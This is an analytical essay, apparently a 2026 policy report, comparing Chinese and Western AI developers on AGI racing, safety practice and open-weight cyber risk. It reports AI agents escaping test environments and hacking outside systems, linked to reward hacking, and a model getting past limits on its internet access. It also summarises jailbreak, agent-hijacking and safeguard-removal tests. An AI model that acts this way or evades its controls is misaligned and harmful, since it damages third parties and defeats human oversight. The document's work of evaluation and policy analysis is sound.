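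In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States had a responsibility to develop and govern AI together and to keep it under human control (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Li repeated the point about human control in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, Xi described AI as a source of economic growth and called for more cooperation. Trump told the summit that America led the world in superintelligence and would accept no global rules that might slow it down. Washington had tightened its chip controls that week (The Standard, *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*).

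None of these statements announces a Chinese attempt to reach AGI first, but they are only weak evidence against one. A country that is behind gains from cooperation and would ask for it whether or not it was secretly racing. The Believer dismissed similar remarks in 2025 as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming the Americans. The talk of human control does make it harder to defend the old assumption that Chinese leaders ignore AGI merely because it hasn't occurred to them, since they have evidently heard that machines could escape control. But worrying about a technology doesn't imply wanting it first, and some governments worry because they think a rival will get it.

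Recorded Future went much further in 2025, judging that China "almost certainly" regards leadership in the race to AGI as critical to national security. In intelligence reports, "almost certainly" means a probability well above 90%. The 2017 plan doesn't list AGI among its aims, so it can't justify that much confidence. Recorded Future also concluded that the spread of AI through the economy, rather than invention, would decide who benefited most, which is close to what the sceptics think Beijing believes.

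Many of the sceptics rely on each other, so there are fewer independent opinions than there seem to be. The Transformer article is based largely on a paper that its writer was working on with Ó hÉigeartaigh at the time. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lovely and ChinaTalk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, is a more independent voice, because he has spent years studying Chinese AI policy. He told Transformer that the party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. His judgement fits the best available evidence, which is the government's plans and its limits on chip imports. It seems the most likely account of the government's attitude up to 2026.

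### Whether China could start racing later

Sheehan describes a habit of thought, and frightened governments can change their habits quickly. Even Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that America should race to AGI, wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised. This implies that it had not yet mobilised, so he and the sceptics disagreed less about the present than it seemed. He thought that China would come to see the importance of AGI, and that America should use the time before it did.

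China's present attitude doesn't rule out a later race to AGI. The party reacted to R1 within weeks, and it would have a much stronger reason to act if an American laboratory came visibly close to AGI. American talk of dominance might prompt it to act sooner. A possible future race calls for different policies from one that has already begun. If China is already racing, an American slowdown gives up part of the lead. If it isn't, there may still be time to agree on limits, and an American crash programme could start a race.

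If the Chinese government changed its mind about racing to AGI, new chip factories would take years to build. But within months it could make companies pool the chips they already own, and the million or so from 2024 would form a large cluster even if many were of poor quality. That is a reason to watch what the state does with existing data centres as well as how many chips Huawei makes.

ChinaTalk named the signs that would change its verdict: the government or major investors concentrating resources in one place, along with a change in public tone. Two other signs would be useful. One is Chinese companies no longer releasing their best models, especially if several stopped at once and without a commercial reason. The other is Beijing dropping its own limits on Nvidia chip purchases and buying every chip Washington allowed, which outsiders would see fairly soon in Nvidia's sales.

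## Whether developers outside the West are less careful

A developer that isn't trying to win a race can still cause a disaster by being careless. Many people assume that Chinese laboratories cut corners, because their authoritarian government wants results and no newspaper or court will expose them for it. Many others assume that the Chinese Communist Party will hold its laboratories back, because it would never tolerate AI it couldn't control.

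Amodei makes a version of the first assumption in his essay on pacing. In a passage Qian quotes, he calls the Chinese projects that might overtake American ones "unpaced", which implies that nobody in China would be slowing them down.

Confirming that authoritarian rule makes developers careless would require comparing Chinese developers with Western ones in a similar position. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a rival's decisive lead can drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners, which can happen in any country. A company that is behind and short of money is probably under more pressure than the leader. If DeepSeek tests its models badly, the reason could be that it is behind its competitors rather than that it operates under authoritarian rule.

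Evidence for the second assumption would be a case in which Chinese officials stopped a model because of what it could do, such as help build a weapon, rather than what it might say about the party. The United States has already stopped a model on such grounds, which shows that a government doesn't have to be authoritarian to hold a laboratory back. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

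### What Chinese developers must do before release

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public in mainland China a service that can influence opinion. The measures don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

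A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests and lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should decline.

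A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is an insult or a politically awkward remark, but not if a single answer could help someone spread a disease. A Chinese model can therefore pass a demanding official test without anyone having checked whether it could give that kind of help.

The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly found that the binding rules as a whole mostly govern applications and their effects on users, The Indian Express reports in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The rules don't require developers of frontier models to assess risks based on what a model can do.

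### Official and voluntary work on severe risks

Chinese institutions have written a good deal about severe risks, but mostly in documents that bind nobody.

| Document | Date | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | 2023 | Binding | Content and data of public services |
| Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | 2025 | Binding | Serious incidents, reported to the authorities |
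| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | Will be mandatory | Safety of AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Voluntary | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | 2025 | Voluntary | Severe risks from frontier models |
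| Chinese companies' AI Safety Commitments | 2024 | Voluntary | Testing, safety teams and transparency |

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most official statement of the Chinese government's concerns about AI. A national standards committee writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and covered the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced.

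*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, says in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its progress will outrun human foresight and control. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) lists some of the behaviour the new version covers, including models that obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. American safety researchers would recognise all of these. But the framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority", and SemiAnalysis notes that it imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability.

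The policy on agents, which three government bodies issued in May 2026, goes further and names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A duty to "improve" is hard to enforce, but China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final standard makes developers test for loss of control before release, it will be the best evidence so far that the Chinese state restrains the country's laboratories.

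Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in July 2025 that resembles those of Western companies. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework shows that people in China know how to do this kind of work, but not that the companies with the strongest models do it.

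Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, promising to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Z.ai had already joined Western companies in the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit that May, which included publishing a safety framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had not published one and told the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one, so signing was a poor guide to what either company would do.

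Differences in law explain some of the apparently greater openness of Western developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the Future of Life Institute observed that American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

### Tests of Chinese models' safeguards

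Testers can measure some kinds of care directly, by trying to make a model misbehave. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, gave the main results in a press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One group of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Users can't work out from the ratio alone how often this happens, because "12 times" could mean 12% of attacks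 compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%.

With a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. A difference this large is hard to explain as an accident of testing. But because CAISI tests downloaded copies, the results don't reflect any extra filters on DeepSeek's own website.

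CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This matters to anyone who uses DeepSeek's models to learn about Chinese politics, but it isn't a sign of carelessness, because Chinese law requires developers to control political content. The same models were easy to jailbreak, which suggests that a company can be strict about the content its regulator checks and lax about other dangers.

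In the same press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one company's models, so the evaluation couldn't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general, or even about Chinese AI.

CAISI's later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows how much Chinese models differ. Its testers gave each model a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

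GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to turn known software faults into working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

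It is debatable whether a careful developer would want those tasks refused. Defenders also write attacks to find out which faults matter. The Standard reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored how willingly and in how much detail the models answered, but not whether their answers were correct. A model that gives confident but wrong answers therefore does worse on this test than one that evades the questions, even though both are about equally useless to a terrorist.

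The comparison with American models has a more serious weakness. CAISI ran the American models with all the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, including separate programs that screen requests. It ran the Chinese models without such programs, as someone who had downloaded them could. This set-up is right for finding out what a malicious user can get from each model, but not for judging how carefully Z.ai runs its own service, which CAISI didn't test. Comparing Chinese open-weight models with American ones such as gpt-oss, all without separate screening programs, would be much fairer to the developers.

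### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct as well as their models. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows four of these areas.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
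|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
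| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies have an average grade of 0.74, and the six Western ones average 1.54. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for almost all of the difference, since the other three Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77. Nine companies are too few for firm conclusions, but the grades fit a division between leaders and followers at least as well as one between the West and China.

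Z.ai and Alibaba both got their best grade, a C-, on current harms, ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. That area includes independent tests of how models behave, so the grade depends less on what a company chooses to publish. Both failed risk assessment, where graders needed evidence of internal testing. The institute says it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice.

Other features of the index may raise or lower the Chinese grades. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire, though xAI and Mistral didn't answer it either. The institute gave the graders a summary of Chinese regulation to help them understand the Chinese companies. The institute says these companies' ratings largely reflect that regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

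Z.ai's record on long-term dangers is harder to excuse as a lack of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Seven months later, a new report gave the company an F for existential safety and described leaving the matter to the government as "complete passivity". Meta and xAI also got an F, and no company got higher than a D+.

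### What companies publish

SemiAnalysis measured disclosure on a much larger scale, looking at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). Only nine models had one by the day of release. SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

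The 3.6% would be higher under a more generous count. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis didn't extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that released a model in eight sizes and published results only for the largest would score one out of eight. The total also included 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the shares to rank companies by safety, and stressed that a company may test a model without publishing the results.

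SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, so its report doesn't show how much more they disclose. The leading American companies publish long safety reports with some major models, and the Chinese companies mostly don't. But the American companies are far from open. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Stanford's AI Index, points out that nearly all leading developers publish capability scores but leave large gaps in tests of responsible behaviour. The average score on an index of developer transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, but the index also covers training data and computing power, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that developers disclosed less about safety.

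### Western laboratories by the same standard

The companies with the best grades had the most serious known accidents of 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR, an independent organisation that investigated the attack, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The Australian government said in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a health portal.

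If a Chinese company's agents had done this, many people in Washington would have taken it as proof that authoritarian laboratories are reckless. By the same standard, the accidents are evidence of carelessness at OpenAI and Anthropic. They don't show that these companies are more careless than Chinese ones, though, because outsiders learn about only some accidents:

known accidents = actual accidents × share noticed × share disclosed

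Suppose one laboratory has ten accidents, notices eight and discloses all eight, while another has 20, notices ten and discloses none. The first would look worse although it had half as many accidents.

Companies probably disclose a smaller share of incidents in China than in the United States. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents anyway. Z.ai took down its public list of software faults that its GLM-5.3 model had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

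Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also reviewed Chinese laboratories' technical papers. The laboratories describe agents that exploited network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems. None reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside party. But OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack largely on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, and Chinese developers face the same problem. In June researchers at Alibaba called it an "inevitable consequence" of continued training towards an imperfect goal. In August Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AISI, according to The Standard, so Chinese models are evidently capable of similar behaviour.

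The American companies did slow down after their accidents. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got past limits on its internet access, it said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses count in the companies' favour, although they came only after the failures, and they weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible.

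Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported from the index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models become too dangerous. Some made the pledge depend on what their competitors do. A Chinese company that never made such a pledge can't be judged on whether it kept one, which is one reason to judge companies by what they do.

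American companies could also protect their models more carefully. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a scale developed by RAND. Security at that level may keep out criminals, but not the best government hackers. Anthropic admitted this in its August risk report and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level. If Chinese state hackers stole a frontier model, they could run it without its developer's monitoring, however carefully the developer had tested it.

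### What Chinese researchers and officials say

Several prominent Chinese scientists have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In March 2024, Zhang and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in Beijing in calling for red lines, including one against AI copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. Yi Zeng was also one of the seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute.

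These are a few senior academics who chose to sign, so they can't represent the engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Surveys avoid some of this problem, but the large one that Rendall and colleagues cite pooled 2,778 experts from many countries. In it, 40% of researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. This pooled figure can't show whether Chinese researchers worry more or less than others.

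Tse, who works with both groups, told The Standard that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. His organisation promotes cooperation on safety, so he has some reason to stress agreement. According to the same article, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can control, while Americans argue about whether it could end humanity.

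However, officials have become more specific. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done. Two weeks later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

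Translation can make Chinese statements about AI safety sound closer to Western concerns than they are. The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". When China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI *ānquán*, he was worried about American models attacking Chinese infrastructure. An official can take that danger seriously without asking Chinese developers to do anything about their own models.

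### Which differences are real

Some differences are well supported. China's binding rules require much more testing of what models say than of what they can do. DeepSeek's 2025 models were far easier to misuse and hijack than the American models that CAISI tested. The three leading Western companies also publish much more about severe risks than any large Chinese developer does.

Most of the other apparent differences could be differences in disclosure. Outsiders don't know how thoroughly Alibaba or DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or how many accidents they have had. Secrecy is itself a danger, because other developers can't learn from an accident they never hear about and foreign governments can't prepare for its effects. But a laboratory that hides its tests may still be running them, and in that case the right response might be an agreement to exchange results.

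The belief that Beijing would let its laboratories do anything to win and the belief that it would stop a model over the risk of losing control are equally speculative. Western companies behind the market leaders got much the same grades as Chinese ones, which suggests that a company's position in the market matters more than its government. Chinese officials talk about loss of control, but they are not publicly known to have stopped a model because of it.

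## What models from a follower let others do

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over how people use the model, even if it tested the model thoroughly first. The risk of misuse then depends much more on what the model can do, who can get it and how easily they can remove its safeguards than on how it ranks against American models.

### Why rank is the wrong measure

Suppose an American company builds the first model that can break into a poorly defended office network. It keeps the weights to itself, screens requests and closes suspicious accounts. A second company reaches the same level two months later and takes the same precautions. A third gets there four months after that and posts its weights online. The third company came last, but it alone decides when everyone gets the ability:

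date of free access = date of the first capable model + lag of the first capable open-weight model

In this example the lag is six months. If the leader builds something far better in the meantime, its lead grows, but the office network is still exposed in month six. The developer's nationality doesn't affect that date either, because an American company that published an equally capable model would expose the network in the same way.

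Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report. But this protects a hospital, for example, only if the vulnerabilities are fixed and the hospital installs the fixes.

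A single threshold is also a simplification, because some networks are much better protected than others. Each improvement in open-weight models puts more networks within attackers' reach.

### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

The British government's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

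AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The range of four to seven months therefore describes one model on two kinds of test. V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must have been longer than seven months.

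For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the evidence is limited. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also matched the Chinese models with American ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had observed. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

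Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* similarly reports that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, which gives no sign that the gap is narrowing further. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched the leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities in two private tests. Finding a vulnerability is only an early part of an attack, so a model can match the leaders at that and still be months behind at carrying out a whole attack.

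A study by the research firm Lyptus, which The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes, shows why a widening gap offers so little protection. Lyptus measured hacking tasks by how long human experts need for them. In early 2026 the best models had an even chance of completing a three-hour task, and that length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months as well. A follower that is one doubling behind can manage tasks half as long:

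follower's task length = leader's task length × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If the leading model can complete three-hour tasks, the follower can complete tasks of an hour and a half. After another doubling, the leader would manage six-hour tasks and the follower three-hour tasks, so the gap would have grown from an hour and a half to three hours. Open-weight models would still be able to do three-hour tasks 5.7 months after the leader first could.

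### Kimi K3: far behind, or three months behind

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment tested the model on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real faults in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives a model credit for each stage it reaches towards a working attack. At the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

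The table includes some figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | step 17 of 32 | step 11 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | 1 | none | 6 or 7 |

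One could argue from this table that China is far behind, since Kimi K3 got less than half the American score on ExploitBench and never reached the most serious stage.

But the single completed attack suggests that China was a little over three months behind. The first model to finish The Last Ones was Mythos Preview in April 2026, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to the news site tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Kimi K3 came out 100 days later. The lag is nearer five months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's own staff could first use Mythos Preview.

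Kimi K3 succeeded at this attack in one of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the best model of April. That difference could be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed once or not at all in about 15% of ten-run tests. Kimi K3 may therefore have been level with April's best model. It was clearly behind the better July models, because a model with a true success rate of 60%, like theirs, would do this poorly in only about one in 600 tests.

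Both descriptions are accurate, but they are useful to different people. "Far behind" helps someone who wants to know which country has the best hacking model. The owner of a weakly defended network needs to know when a stranger could first download a model that sometimes completes such an attack. That date was the end of July 2026, when Moonshot AI had promised to release the weights.

An unreliable model is also more useful to a criminal than to most customers. With a 10% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 networks like the simulated one could expect to succeed on ten. That is an upper estimate for real networks, because The Last Ones has no defenders or alarms, contains a deliberate route through the network and starts with the attacker already inside.

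The testers obtained the American scores by switching off the safeguards around the closed models, to find out what the models could do at their best. An ordinary criminal can't do that to a model on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone without special access could therefore reach Kimi K3's 32% more easily than the American 76%.

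Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reached much the same result with its own copy of the model in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began solving them in early 2026. Kimi K3 did not solve any of Irregular's hardest tests, which use real targets.

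### One month later

The joint test's reassuring result, no arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks, soon stopped being good evidence about Chinese models in general. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic ran it through ExploitBench and counted 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The set-up was different, so these numbers can't be compared directly with those in the table above, but the two models performed almost equally.

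The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of it for another model to train on. This is plausible, and would mean that American safeguards also slow copying. Judging by GLM-5.3, any such delay can be brief, since a developer can train for hacking directly.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to describe Z.ai's free model, GLM-5.3, as dangerous. But CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so the claim about its ability doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. The claim about its safeguards depends more on Anthropic, whose researchers used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude, but Anthropic may have prepared Claude for them.

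Users of an open-weight model can weaken its safeguards by altering the model instead of having to trick them. Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and still did most of its normal work as well as before.

Downloading a model is easier than running it, especially if the model is large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government or a well-funded gang could rent those. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would fit on two or three H100s. Its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours. Anthropic says this cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of attention from one of its researchers. A beginner might need much longer.

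Closed models have since passed a harder threshold. In AISI's tests of December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run, although the network had no planned route to a takeover. If the lag of four to seven months also applies here, an open-weight model would do the same between January and April 2027, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September. That date is far from certain. The chip shortage may lengthen the lag, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. For example, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

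### Whose models attackers use

The best-known case of AI-run espionage involved an American model, Anthropic's Claude. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude for a spying campaign. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, calls it the first large-scale campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, from the summary site AgentLab, puts the automated share of the work at 80% to 90%.

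Banning Chinese models would not have prevented this campaign, and Claude's safeguards didn't prevent it either. But the group's requests went through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic was able to notice them. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer could have seen what it was doing.

By 2026 attackers could switch between models from several countries. ARTEX is a hacking program that a Chinese security engineer posted online for authorised testing in July 2026. It has no AI model of its own. Users connect it to Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi and type in a goal, and software agents carry out most of the attack. By November Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state groups using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). One was Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into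 at least eight American telephone companies.

Microsoft says that ARTEX contains no new attack techniques. It makes known ones faster, and the FBI warns that people with little technical skill can use it. Better tools can therefore make a model more useful to attackers even if the model itself doesn't improve, and tests of the model alone won't show this.

The security company CrowdStrike found that one China-linked group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under two weeks, but confirmed that the attackers had broken in and remained active at only nine of them, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A person directed the campaign throughout.

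A model's origin makes some difference to attackers. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that the FBI could link to attackers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the bureau attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when users described their work as security testing. An American developer could match all three. Many of the known users also have links to China and might have chosen a Chinese model anyway.

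US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further than the FBI. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports his claims that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models and that Iran had used one to knock out refrigeration in French supermarkets. He gave no evidence for the claim about Iran, and Chinese state media denied that a Chinese model was involved. Chinese models being the most common in one hacking tool doesn't show that all AI attacks use them, and the group that used Claude in 2025 didn't need one.

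When assessing a model's risk, it is more useful to ask who can still monitor or withdraw it once someone misuses it than where it was built. Judging by origin would make the 2025 campaign an American danger because it used Claude, although Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for it. It would also make Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents a Chinese danger. Anthropic can monitor and withdraw Claude. DeepSeek can close accounts on its own service, but neither it nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy running in North Korea.

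Developers can also lose control over who uses a closed model. Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal the digital keys that customers use to reach AI models, then using those keys to pay for more thefts. This is a smaller problem than losing the weights, because a developer can cancel a stolen key once it finds out. But checking customers' identities is of limited use if criminals can use those customers' keys.

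### The case for open weights

AISI, which measured the danger, also lists the benefits of open weights. A hospital or a foreign government can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and can adapt the model to its own work. The developer can't change or retire a model that others depend on. For a country that fears losing access to American AI, this independence may matter more than having a model that is a few months more advanced.

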